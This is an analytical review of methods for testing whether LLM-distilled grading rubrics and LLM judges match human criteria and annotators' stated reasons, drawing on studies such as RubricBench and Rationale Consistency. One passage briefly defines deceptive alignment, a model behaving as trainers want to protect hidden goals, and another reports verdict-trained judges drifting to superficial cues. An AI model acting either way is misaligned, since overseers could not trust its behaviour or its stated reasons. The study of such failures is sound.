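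### Criteria that the prompt supplied

Meng and Mao's prompt supplied all six human criteria, so the search did not have to discover any of them, although it could drop one. A recall of 0.83 is therefore not evidence that the method would have found Sentence Fluency on its own.

The hypergeometric test accounts for the number of human criteria in the pool, but it assumes that a search unrelated to human standards would be equally likely to select any of the ten criteria, which is probably false. The LLM had to add criteria that differed from content, organization, word choice and the other basic ones. Its additions, such as Engagement and Impact, may be harder for an LLM to score in a way that tracks anyone's grades. A search could then favor the six basic criteria regardless of which qualities the raters cared about.

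Another experiment by Meng and Mao suggests that a pool without the human list could look quite different. They had a small model, Qwen-7B, propose its own principles for grading ASAP essays, and analyzed 600 responses. The principles varied widely and followed no common standard. DeepSeek-V2.5, the larger model they used in the search, might have been more consistent, but they did not try building its pool without the six criteria.

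The other three datasets did not allow a meaningful overlap test. For SummEval, the settings restricted rules to the four human criteria in the prompt, so any rule would have had a precision of 1.00. Relish and Amazon had no human list of criteria for comparison.

### Six human criteria or five

The ASAP++ annotators scored five traits, and Evidence and Support, the sixth criterion on the human list, is not one of them. *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring* (2023) and *Context is Enough* (2025) both list only those five for the two assignments that Meng and Mao used. Meng and Mao do not explain where the sixth came from.

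The rules may list evidence separately from content. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) defines Ideas and Content as how fully an essay develops its ideas, how clearly it expresses them and how effectively it supports them. By that definition, evidence is part of a human criterion, not a separate one. It can therefore be counted in at least three defensible ways, which lead to different conclusions.

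| Treatment of Evidence and Support | Matches | Precision | Recall | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate human criterion, as in Meng and Mao's list | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.024 |
| Not on the human list | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Merged with Ideas and Content | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

(Merging the two criteria leaves nine in the pool, five of them human, and a learned list of four.)

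How finely a list divides the subject can matter even more. *ICLE++* (2026), which describes a set of essays with detailed trait scores, splits the ASAP++ content trait into thesis clarity, persuasiveness, development and coherence, and splits sentence fluency into cohesion and sentence structure. Suppose a search returned those six criteria along with organization, vocabulary and technical quality, which correspond to the other three ASAP++ traits. The nine criteria would cover roughly the same subject matter as the five in ASAP++, but only organization has the same name in both lists, so the Jaccard similarity would be 1/13, or 0.08. Also matching vocabulary with word choice and technical quality with conventions would raise it to 3/11, or 0.27.

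### Names and guidelines

Meng and Mao compared the names of the criteria but not their guidelines, which can understate overlap as well as exaggerate it. In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, the definition of "Word Choice" includes engaging the reader and suiting the audience, so the human list partly covers two of the pool's supposedly nonhuman criteria, "Engagement and Impact" and "Audience Awareness." It also partly covers a third, "Clarity and Coherence," because "Ideas and Content" includes how clearly the essay expresses its ideas. Only "Originality and Creativity" has no obvious counterpart.

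Counting these partial matches would make the test useless, because nine of the ten criteria in the pool would then have some basis in the human definitions, so five criteria picked at random would all match half the time (126 of 252 possible sets).

Criteria with the same name can also reward different things. The learned guideline for Ideas and Content includes the writer's voice as a criterion at every level. None of the ASAP++ definitions in *Beyond Holistic Scores* or *Context is Enough* mentions voice, and voice is a separate trait for another ASAP assignment. The three versions of Evidence and Support among the best sub-rules count as the same match, although they could give the same essay different scores.

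Even a perfect match with the ASAP++ list would not show that the rule names the criteria behind the original scores. The search learned from the original overall scores, but the trait scores come from Mathias and Bhattacharyya's annotators, and the *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring* describes the two as independent for these assignments. The original raters may therefore have used different criteria from those on the list. For example, they may have cared little about spelling and punctuation. If so, leaving out Conventions was correct, and the overlap test penalized the rule for it.

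### A test with independent human rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that avoids some of these problems. It contains 1,147 pairs of LLM answers to instructions about coding, science, safety and other subjects. The pairs are difficult ones from existing collections of human preferences. In many, the answer that people rejected looks better at first glance because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

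Each instruction comes with a human rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions. Two annotators wrote rubrics independently, and a senior reviewer combined them, keeping only the items both annotators agreed on. The annotators saw only the instruction, so they could not write criteria to justify a favorite answer.

LLMs also wrote rubrics, using five published methods. Another LLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then compared each generated item with the human items. It counted a match only if the two would accept and reject essentially the same answers. A general question about quality does not match a specific one about structure, and two partial matches do not add up to a full one. The results go into three measures:

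recall = human items with at least one match / all human items

unmatched rate = generated items with no match / all generated items

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), where precision = 1 − unmatched rate

Suppose a human rubric has five items and a generated one has ten. Three generated items match human items, but two of them match the same one. Recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and the unmatched rate is 7/10, or 0.70. F1, which is high only if recall and precision are both high, is 0.34.

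| Method | Average number of items | Recall | Unmatched rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35% | 54% | 0.38 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26% | 74% | 0.25 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40% | 76% | 0.28 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 54% | 69% | 0.38 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 48% | 73% | 0.32 |

These numbers are far below Meng and Mao's precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.83. CheckEval had the highest recall, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because it starts from general criteria that people chose. If so, supplying human criteria raises overlap in their test too.

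The comparison with distilled rules is indirect. The LLMs in this test wrote a new rubric for each instruction, mostly without scored examples, whereas a distilled rule must suit a whole collection of texts and is selected using human scores. Even Auto-Rubric, which originally learned from people's preferences, appears here among methods that derive a rubric from the instruction. The low recall therefore shows how far LLMs are from human criteria when they rely on general knowledge, as Meng and Mao's LLM did when it wrote its proposals.

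The unmatched rate is partly due to rubric length. Most of the human rubrics have four to six items. If OpenRubric's 15.4 items included exactly one match for each item in a six-item human rubric, 61% of OpenRubric's items would still match nothing. Length cannot explain TICK's unmatched rate of 74%, because TICK's rubrics had about as many items as the human ones.

The matching is also less reliable than the raw agreement rate suggests. People who checked 200 of the generated items agreed with Qwen's decisions 79% of the time. If about 70% of those items had no match, a program that always answered "no match" would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. If Qwen and the checkers each found matches for 30% of the items, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.50.

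### The effect on judgements

Low overlap would matter less if the generated rubrics still led to the right decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the same judge no rubric, a rubric it had written, or the human rubric, and counting how often it chose the answer people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
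| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some judges did worse than that because many of the pairs were selected for having a misleadingly attractive loser. The human rubric beat the judge's own by 22 to 28 points, and the gap was not much smaller for the stronger models. (Newer models may write better rubrics.)

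Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Even a few human items helped, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two chosen at random.

It is tempting to conclude that accuracy depends on overlap, but the differences among the five methods do not clearly support this. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, CheckEval was right 53.8% of the time and OpenRubric 57.8%, although CheckEval had the higher recall. With Gemini 3 Flash, OpenRubric's recall was 12 points higher than RocketEval's, but its accuracy was only 1.5 points higher. (Zhang and colleagues do not specify which model wrote the rubrics for the overlap figures, so the comparison is rough.)

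One reason may be that recall counts every human item equally, while a decision can depend on a single item. In one example, a user wants Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB and handles every case. The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic, define which queries it supports and provide code for those. The generated rubric includes items for particular software libraries and design patterns, and requires full coverage. One answer claims to handle every case but converts only some queries, while the other explains the problem and offers a limited solution. People preferred the honest answer, but the generated rubric led the judge to choose the other one. Adding every missing item about the code would not have fixed this if the rubric still required full coverage.

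### People using the generated rubrics

Judges might do badly with generated rubrics because they misread the rubrics. To check, Zhang and colleagues had two people experienced in evaluating language models judge 100 of the pairs, using either the human rubric or one written by Gemini.

| Who judged | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People lost 31 points when they switched to the generated rubrics, about as many as Gemini did. The criteria themselves must have favored the wrong answer or failed to separate the two answers, since people presumably didn't misread them. With 100 pairs, each percentage could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to explain the drop.

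The experiment lacks a group that judged the pairs without a rubric, so it can't show whether the generated rubrics helped. They misled people who would have been right 80% of the time without one, but helped slightly if that figure was 55%. The difference matters to a teacher considering a distilled rule, because a bad rule could make grading worse than using none.

The difference between the two rows also matters. With the same human rubrics, people were right nine points more often than Gemini. Some of the judges' errors came from the way they used correct criteria:

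- A rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed to provide it, then chose that answer because it explained the problem better.
- A rubric required a real quarterback from the National Football League and a screenplay format. Neither answer named a real NFL quarterback, so the judge counted the remaining items and picked a winner by total.
- Two answers about drinking water met every item. The judge invented another criterion to break the tie.

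The last case is as much a fault of the rubric as of the judge, since the rubric gave no way to choose. The first two resemble a problem with Meng and Mao's rules, which give every criterion equal weight in an average. Neither a count nor an average can express that a text must satisfy one criterion before the others matter. Two rubrics with the same criteria can therefore rank the same texts differently.

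### Whether an unmatched criterion is a mistake

Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched rate the "hallucination rate", but a criterion that people did not write down may still be relevant. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each item was for its instruction, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human ones, and the average ratings were close, at 3.7 and 3.8. More than half of the generated items match no human item, but fewer than a fifth got the lowest rating, so many of the unmatched ones must be at least loosely connected to the task. These ratings may be too generous, though, because an LLM was judging criteria that another LLM wrote.

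Some of the disagreements are about values. One user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires a request for the rate and forbids calculating from a guess. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic for whatever rate the answer assumes. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure, and an answer that assumes 3% without saying so would be misleading. But another expert might prefer an answer that states its assumption, gives an estimate and then requests the real rate.

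The way Zhang and colleagues produced the human rubrics also makes unmatched items more likely. Suppose two annotators each write six items and agree on four. The reviewer keeps only those four, so two of the six items (33%) in each annotator's original rubric have no match in the final one. An LLM that wrote one of the discarded items would get no credit for it, even though an expert had the same idea. The paper does not report how much the annotators' first drafts overlapped, so it is unclear how closely one expert's rubric would match another's.

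Some evidence comes from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, in which Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on 615 questions from business school cases. They generated a checklist for each question from the instructor's solution. To check the checklists, they had three annotators experienced in grading business cases write their own rubrics and use them to grade LLM answers before seeing the checklists or the resulting scores. Ten of the answers went to all three annotators.

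The annotators' rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and two rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. Only 47% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other, compared with 40% of pairs with one human and one automated score. On one question, the same answer scored anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on which annotator's rubric was used, so judging the generated rubric against a single annotator's could have led to very different conclusions.

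Afterwards, the annotators compared their rubrics with the generated ones and rated each comparison as strongly aligned, "divergent but valid", or divergent and invalid. They put 96% of the comparisons in the first two categories. This supports the idea that an unmatched criterion can be reasonable, but it does not show high overlap, because Patel and colleagues do not report the split between those two categories, and all of these comparisons could have been "divergent but valid".

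This approval was also easier to get than approval of a distilled rule would be. The annotators could read the instructor's solution that the generated rubric was based on, so both rubrics had a common source. Most school essays have no such solution. The annotators also approved the generated rubrics by reading them, which is a lenient test when the criteria are plausible. They rated all of these rubrics at least mainly acceptable, but their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the automated ones.

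### What a fair test would need

The main gap in Meng and Mao's test is that the LLM never builds a pool of criteria without seeing the human ones. The LLM could still see the assignment and some of the essays. If researchers want to supply criteria to save time, they should add an equal number of plausible decoys from other rubrics, such as narrative style or use of sources, so that the human criteria are not the only reasonable choices.

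The pool should also be large enough that a rule can reach significance even if one of its criteria does not match. For example, if people use eight of the 20 criteria in a pool, a rule with six criteria would be significant with five matches, because six criteria picked at random would include at least five matches only 1.8% of the time.

People should write the human rubrics without seeing the learned rule or its scores. Ideally, the people who scored the training texts would write them, before they start scoring. Several people should write rubrics independently, because the overlap between their rubrics shows how much overlap to expect from the rule. If two people's rubrics share only half their criteria, a distilled rule that shares half its criteria with each of them matches them as well as they match each other.

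Comparing guidelines takes more work than comparing names, but researchers could do it by having people score 50 essays with the human guideline for organization, the learned guideline for organization and the human guideline for word choice. If the two organization guidelines describe the same criterion, their scores should agree with each other more closely than either set does with the word choice scores. A high correlation between the organization scores would not be enough to show this, because good essays tend to score well on everything.

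The test also needs a baseline rubric that the same LLM writes without any scored data. If a distilled rule matches five out of six human criteria, and the LLM matches the same five after reading only the assignment, the human scores have added nothing to the overlap. Meng and Mao's random picks are a much weaker baseline, since nobody would choose criteria for an essay rubric at random.

The ASAP collection already includes two assignments better suited to such a test than the two they chose. According to the *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring*, the original data include separate trait scores for these assignments, both of them narratives. Those traits are more likely to reflect what the original raters considered than a list that other people applied later. Both assignments' lists include content, organization and conventions, but one adds style and the other adds voice, word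 choice and sentence fluency. Researchers could learn a rule from each assignment's scores and check whether it matches that assignment's list better than the other's. An LLM that proposed the same criteria for every essay would fail this test, however well those criteria matched either list.

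## Whether the rules match annotators' reasons for particular judgements

A rubric states a general policy, such as "good essays support their claims with evidence", while a rationale explains one judgment, such as "I gave this essay a 3 because nothing supports its claim that computers make people lonely". People who share a policy can still disagree about what is wrong with a particular essay, so a rule that includes all the right criteria may still give the wrong reason for a score.

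Suppose a teacher and an LLM judge grade an essay on the same three criteria and average the results.

| Criterion | Teacher | Judge with the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 4 | 2 |
| Evidence | 2 | 4 |
| Word choice | 3 | 3 |
| Overall | 3 | 3 |

The teacher and the judge used the same criteria and gave the essay the same overall score, but the teacher marked it down for its evidence and the judge for its organization. A student who followed the judge's explanation would rearrange the paragraphs and leave the unsupported claims unchanged.

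Something similar happens with real judges. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had people compare 2,205 pairs of LLM answers in seven languages. The annotators chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice separately. Twelve LLM judges used the same five criteria, so criterion overlap was perfect by design. Another model then estimated how likely it was that each sentence of the human explanation followed from the judge's explanation. The averages ranged from 22.5% for the worst judge to 39.3% for the best. (These figures may be too low, because a judge that makes the same point in less detail gets little credit.)

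The judges' explanations were coherent even when their verdicts were wrong. People who read a sample of explanations for wrong verdicts, without seeing the answers, correctly identified the judge's verdict 87% of the time. Only 2% of the explanations pointed to the annotators' verdict instead. A coherent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a judge's reasons match the annotators', and a researcher has to compare the two sets of reasons directly.

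### Counting the recovered reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a measure called Rationale Consistency, which is the share of people's reasons that a judge recovers. They took their data from HelpSteer3, one of the collections that Xie and colleagues used for Auto-Rubric, because its annotators had also written comments explaining their choices. The calculation has four steps:

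1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair of answers into single reasons. It merges duplicates and drops comments that are vague or conflict with one another.
2. The judge compares the same two answers, lists its reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. Every judge lists the same number of reasons, such as five.
3. Another LLM, Qwen Plus, scores how fully the judge's list expresses each human reason. A reason gets 0 if the judge misses it, contradicts it or mentions it only in general terms, and 1 if the judge gives the same point with its evidence and conditions. Partial matches get 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
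4. The human reasons and the judge's reasons form pairs, with each reason used at most once, so that the total score is as high as possible.

For one pair of answers, the result is

recovered share = total score of the matched reasons / number of human reasons

and Rationale Consistency is the average of these shares.

The one-to-one rule prevents a single broad reason from earning credit several times. Suppose a judge's first reason fully expresses human reason 1 (a score of 1) and mostly expresses human reason 2 (0.75). Its second reason partly expresses human reason 1 (0.5) and has nothing to do with human reason 2. Matching the two first reasons gives a total of 1. Matching them crosswise gives 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the recovered share is 1.25/2, or about 0.63. (The printed prompt asks Qwen Plus only for the best match for each human reason, and it is unclear where the other scores would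 come from.)

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract reasons from annotators' comments, and this step determines what counts as a human reason. The resulting data has 1,000 pairs of answers, with an average of 4.4 reasons per pair. They inspected 93 cases and found that the reasons faithfully reflected the comments. But they instructed GPT-5 to keep only criticisms, so an annotator who chose a story because it was moving might leave no reason in the data. They also kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, which excludes annotators who wrote very little. In the examples they print, each list combines comments from three annotators, so it may not match any one person's reasons.

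In one of their examples, two models reach the right verdict for very different reasons. A user asked for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100 and the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress. The annotators preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini.

| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name Tips | Recovered | Missed |
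| A uses hashtags, which do not suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Recovered | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Recovered | Missed |

So o3 recovered three of the four reasons and o3-mini recovered none. Yet o3-mini did mention the character limit. It praised B for having a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters" and criticized A for not referring to the limit, but it did not point out that A was too long. It had one of the annotators' criteria without their reason. (Even this reason depends on an interpretation. Three of the four ads in A exceed 100 characters, but only if the hashtags count.)

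Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves as its trainers want in order to protect its own different goals. The example is evidence of a superficial comparison, not of a hidden goal.

### Results for 19 models

Even the best of the 19 LLMs that Wang and colleagues tested had a Rationale Consistency of about 0.4, so it recovered fewer than two reasons out of an average of 4.4. More accurate models generally had higher Rationale Consistency, but there were large exceptions. o3 and o3-mini matched people's verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but recovered far fewer reasons. All of these models are at least several months old, and newer ones may do better.

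It is hard to say how bad a score of 0.4 is, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would recover. The length of the list also limits the score, since a judge that lists five reasons can recover at most five out of seven.

When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen Plus as the model that did the matching, the judges' scores hardly changed (an R² of 0.983 between the two sets). But this comparison uses each judge's average over many pairs, so errors in individual matches can cancel out. In one printed example, about a rumor that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized a minister, the score sheet appears to swap two of the matches, which leaves the total unchanged. Two LLMs could also agree because both are too generous or too strict.

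A second check used different annotators and a different kind of text, creative writing. Three annotators compared each of 350 pairs, and Wang and colleagues kept the 207 on which they agreed. The ranking of the judges was similar to the one on HelpSteer3 (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first. This suggests that some judges are generally better than others at recovering people's reasons. Because the two groups of annotators read different texts, the check does not show whether they would give the same reasons for the same choice.

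### Training on verdicts alone

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models as judges with two rewards. The first was 1 if the judge's verdict matched people's and 0 if it did not. The second multiplied this number by a score for the judge's reasons, so a judge got no reward unless its verdict was correct and it gave at least one of the annotators' reasons.

The score for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the matched reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose people gave four reasons and a judge recovers two of them. If those two are first and third on its list, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

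| Training | Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also covered the reasons, that share fell to 0.05%. Both versions learned to give correct verdicts about equally well during training. Wang and colleagues think the verdict-only model learns to use easier cues because checking an answer's details takes more effort and adds little to its reward.

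Training on reasons as well as verdicts also improved verdicts on new material. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that require knowledge and reasoning, the larger model's accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. But Rationale Consistency on creative writing was only 0.014 higher than with no training, so most of the advantage over verdict-only training came from avoiding the decline that verdict-only training caused. Rewarding reasons alone did not work, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

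RuAE, the evaluator that Meng and Mao trained, could have drifted from people's reasons in the same way while its scores improved, because its reward depends on scores and rankings. Chain-of-Rule does not retrain the judge, but the search that finds its rules also selects them only for the scores they produce.

### Applying the measure to a distilled rule

No published study appears to have used Rationale Consistency to test a distilled scoring rule. Such a test would require a dataset with both annotators' choices and their comments, such as HelpSteer3. The researcher would learn the rule from the choices alone, have a judge apply it to new pairs of answers, and compare the judge's reasons with the annotators' comments.

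A rule yields reasons for a particular choice only when a judge applies it. For example, a judge applying the criterion "Evidence and Support" might give the reason "B cites a survey and A cites nothing." The researcher could therefore treat the judge's analysis under each sub-rule as one reason, if the sub-rule favored one of the answers. A sub-rule on which the answers tied did not contribute to the choice.

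The judge would recover some of the annotators' reasons without any rule, so the test needs the same controls as a test of score agreement, such as running the judge with no rule and with a rule from an unrelated task.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* comes close to this test, but it learns its rubrics from people's comments instead of their scores. An LLM writes a rubric that might explain reviewers' comments on particular passages, then uses the rubric to predict comments and revises it where the predictions are wrong. In the final test, the LLM is given a new document, a passage and the rubric, and predicts the reviewer's comment. Another LLM scores the prediction from 0 to 10 according to whether it raises the same concern as the real comment, at the same level of detail.

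| Task | No rubric | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay review | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Review of research proposals | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The average makes the rubrics look more useful than they were on naturally occurring feedback, which only the first two tasks used. For the other seven, an LLM wrote the documents and the comments came from existing rubrics or grading criteria, so it is unsurprising that a learned rubric helped predict them. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, was on one of these seven, a cybersecurity task. The gain on research proposals was smaller than the standard deviation between runs without a rubric (0.57).

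On essays, the LLM predicted most comments well without a rubric, perhaps because it was told which passage the reviewer had chosen. A judge with a distilled rule would have to find the problem itself. If even a rubric learned from comments adds only 0.73 points out of 10, a rule learned from scores may add very little.

### How strict the matching should be

A researcher also has to decide what counts as a match, and this decision can determine which rule does best. Suppose one rule for judging the Tips ads has the sub-rule "follows the instructions", and another has two sub-rules, "names the product" and "stays within the length limit". Both rules lead the judge to choose B. The table shows how many of the four human reasons each rule recovers.

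| Matching method | "Follows the instructions" | The two specific sub-rules |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-rule can match several reasons | Up to 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| A sub-rule can match only one reason | At most 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Generic sub-rules cannot match | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The general rule wins with the first method and loses with the others. It covers all four reasons only if using hashtags counts as a failure to follow the instructions. If a match must also favor the same answer, the rule covers at most three, because the fourth reason is a criticism of B. A researcher who tried all three methods could report the one that made their rule look best. Researchers should therefore choose the method before seeing any results, and test the matching prompt on separate examples.

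One-to-one matching is stricter but not always fairer, because a rule with four sub-rules can recover at most four of seven reasons, even if its criteria cover all seven. The rule's author could also raise this limit without changing the rule's requirements. For example, splitting "follows the instructions" into sub-rules for requested content, stated limits and suitable format would raise the maximum for the Tips ads from one reason to three. How the criteria are divided affects criterion overlap in the same way.

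A test that rejects generic reasons can also reject some of the annotators' own reasons. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) prompts an LLM to accept a judge's rationale only if it identifies a specific, substantive difference between the answers. Calling one answer "more accurate" is not enough, and neither is a point about formatting. The annotators' complaint about hashtags might fail this test.

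Generic reasons may be especially common when people score answers rather than rank them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who ranked two answers described the differences between them, sometimes in detail. Annotators who rated a correct answer on its own usually wrote only that it had followed the instruction. The sub-rule "follows the instructions" would then match the whole written reason, but a strict matching prompt would give it no credit. A better policy would let a generic sub-rule match a generic human reason, but not a specific one.

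Researchers could also report separate scores for criteria and reasons. On the Tips ads, o3-mini would score 1 out of 4 for criteria, because it considered the length limit, and 0 out of 4 for reasons.

### Features learned from preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, have compared patterns learned from people's choices with people's written explanations. They did not distill a scoring rule, but their method also produces short descriptions that people can read. It has three stages:

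1. A program turns each answer in a pair into an embedding and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. An LLM looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second LLM applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the results correlate significantly with its activity.
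3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for differences in length.

The first two stages find how the answers differ, without using people's choices. The regression then finds which differences are associated with an answer being chosen. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A reward model that people cannot interpret reached 0.766.

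A feature can predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The annotators probably objected to the irrelevance of these mentions rather than to environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. In the examples that Movva and colleagues print, sustainability has little to do with the question. One user asked how to build a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

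Some annotators in this dataset explained their choices, and the method never used those explanations. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 check, for 5,000 pairs, whether the explanation mentioned any of the four most active features. GPT-5 found at least one match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

The 27-point difference is good evidence that the features capture some of what people talk about. But the 33.3% shows that inactive features can often match too. If features match independently, these figures imply that each active feature matches an explanation about 21% of the time and each inactive one about 10%.

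This test is easier to pass than Rationale Consistency in two ways. One match is enough, so an explanation with three reasons counts as matched even if the other two have no match. Under the matching prompt, direction also doesn't matter, so a rule that rewards what the annotator disliked could pass. If an annotator writes "I liked the list" and the feature is the absence of a list, GPT-5 should still count a match.

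The test also does not use the regression. A feature can match an explanation even if it has no effect on the predicted choice, so we can't tell from the 60.4% whether the features that best predict choices are the ones people mention. A test of a distilled rule would have to count only the sub-rules that favored the chosen text.

In one mismatch, an annotator chose an outline for a 20-minute story because it was the most structured, but the most active feature was a focus on time and time management. The outline gave the length of each part in minutes, so the feature describes the answer correctly, but it isn't why the annotator chose it.

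A researcher could easily copy the random baseline by matching people's explanations against the sub-rules that favored the chosen text, then against an equal number of sub-rules on which the texts tied. If both sets match equally often, the matches are no evidence that the rule identifies the reasons for a particular choice.

### Extra and false reasons

Rationale Consistency measures the share of human reasons that a judge recovers and ignores everything else the judge lists. Suppose people gave four reasons. A judge that lists three matching reasons scores 0.75, and so does a judge that lists the same three but falsely adds that the answer contains a spelling mistake and a made-up quotation. Requiring lists of equal length stops a judge from gaining an advantage by listing more reasons, but it does not penalize false ones. False reasons at the end of a list also do not lower the average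 precision used in training.

This favors distilled rules with long lists of criteria, since each added sub-rule is another chance to match. A researcher can correct for it by also reporting precision, the share of the judge's reasons that match a human one. In the example, precision is 1.00 for the first judge and 0.60 for the second.

Mikhailov and colleagues compare the judge's explanation with the human one on three separate measures. Coverage is how far the human explanation follows from the judge's, support is how far the judge's explanation follows from the human one, and contradiction is how far the judge's explanation conflicts with the human one.

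| Judge | Coverage | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3% | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.6% | 21.7% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 14.1% | 6.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 had the same coverage, but the human explanations supported much more of what DeepSeek-V3 wrote. Longer explanations also changed support more than coverage. The judges wrote about twice as much when each criterion had a separate request as when one request included all five. Coverage rose from 29.4% to 31.1%, while support fell from 22.5% to 12.7%.

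A reason that the human explanation doesn't mention may still be valid, because the human explanations averaged only 30 words and people can justify the same choice in several ways. Contradictions are more worrying, because either at least one of the two explanations is wrong or they rest on different standards. To count extra reasons separately from false ones, someone has to check each unmatched reason against the text.

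All of these figures also depend on how well a model recognizes when two people, or a person and a judge, have made the same point. Mikhailov and colleagues did not check their coverage, support and contradiction scores against human judgments. They did check the same kind of model on an apparently easier task, telling which answer a judge's explanation favored. It agreed with people 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92% of the time. Before testing a rule, a researcher should have two people match a sample of reasons by hand and check whether the model agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other.

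## How far annotators' stated reasons can serve as the standard

When a rule's reasons differ from an annotator's comments, either the rule or the comments could be wrong. A teacher who writes "I gave this essay a 3 because nothing supports its main claim" is saying both that the claim lacks support and that this led to the 3. Anyone can check the first by reading the essay, but the second is much harder to check, even for the teacher.

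Treating stated reasons as the standard for a distilled rule depends on four premises:

1. Annotators know what led them to give a score.
2. They report it accurately.
3. They would give the same reasons on another day, or if someone asked in another way.
4. Different annotators share the same reasons, if the search learns one rule from all their scores.

### Whether people know what influenced them

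Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their view, someone who explains a judgment usually infers a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

In one study, 52 passersby compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

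In another study, closer to grading, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent and was warm in one version and cold in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version said that disliking these traits had lowered their overall opinion of him, when in fact their overall opinion had made them dislike the traits. A rater could similarly dislike an essay's opinion and sincerely report that the problem was its word choice.

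People also named influences that had made no difference. In a third study, 152 students read an excerpt from a novel in which a mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the excerpt, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

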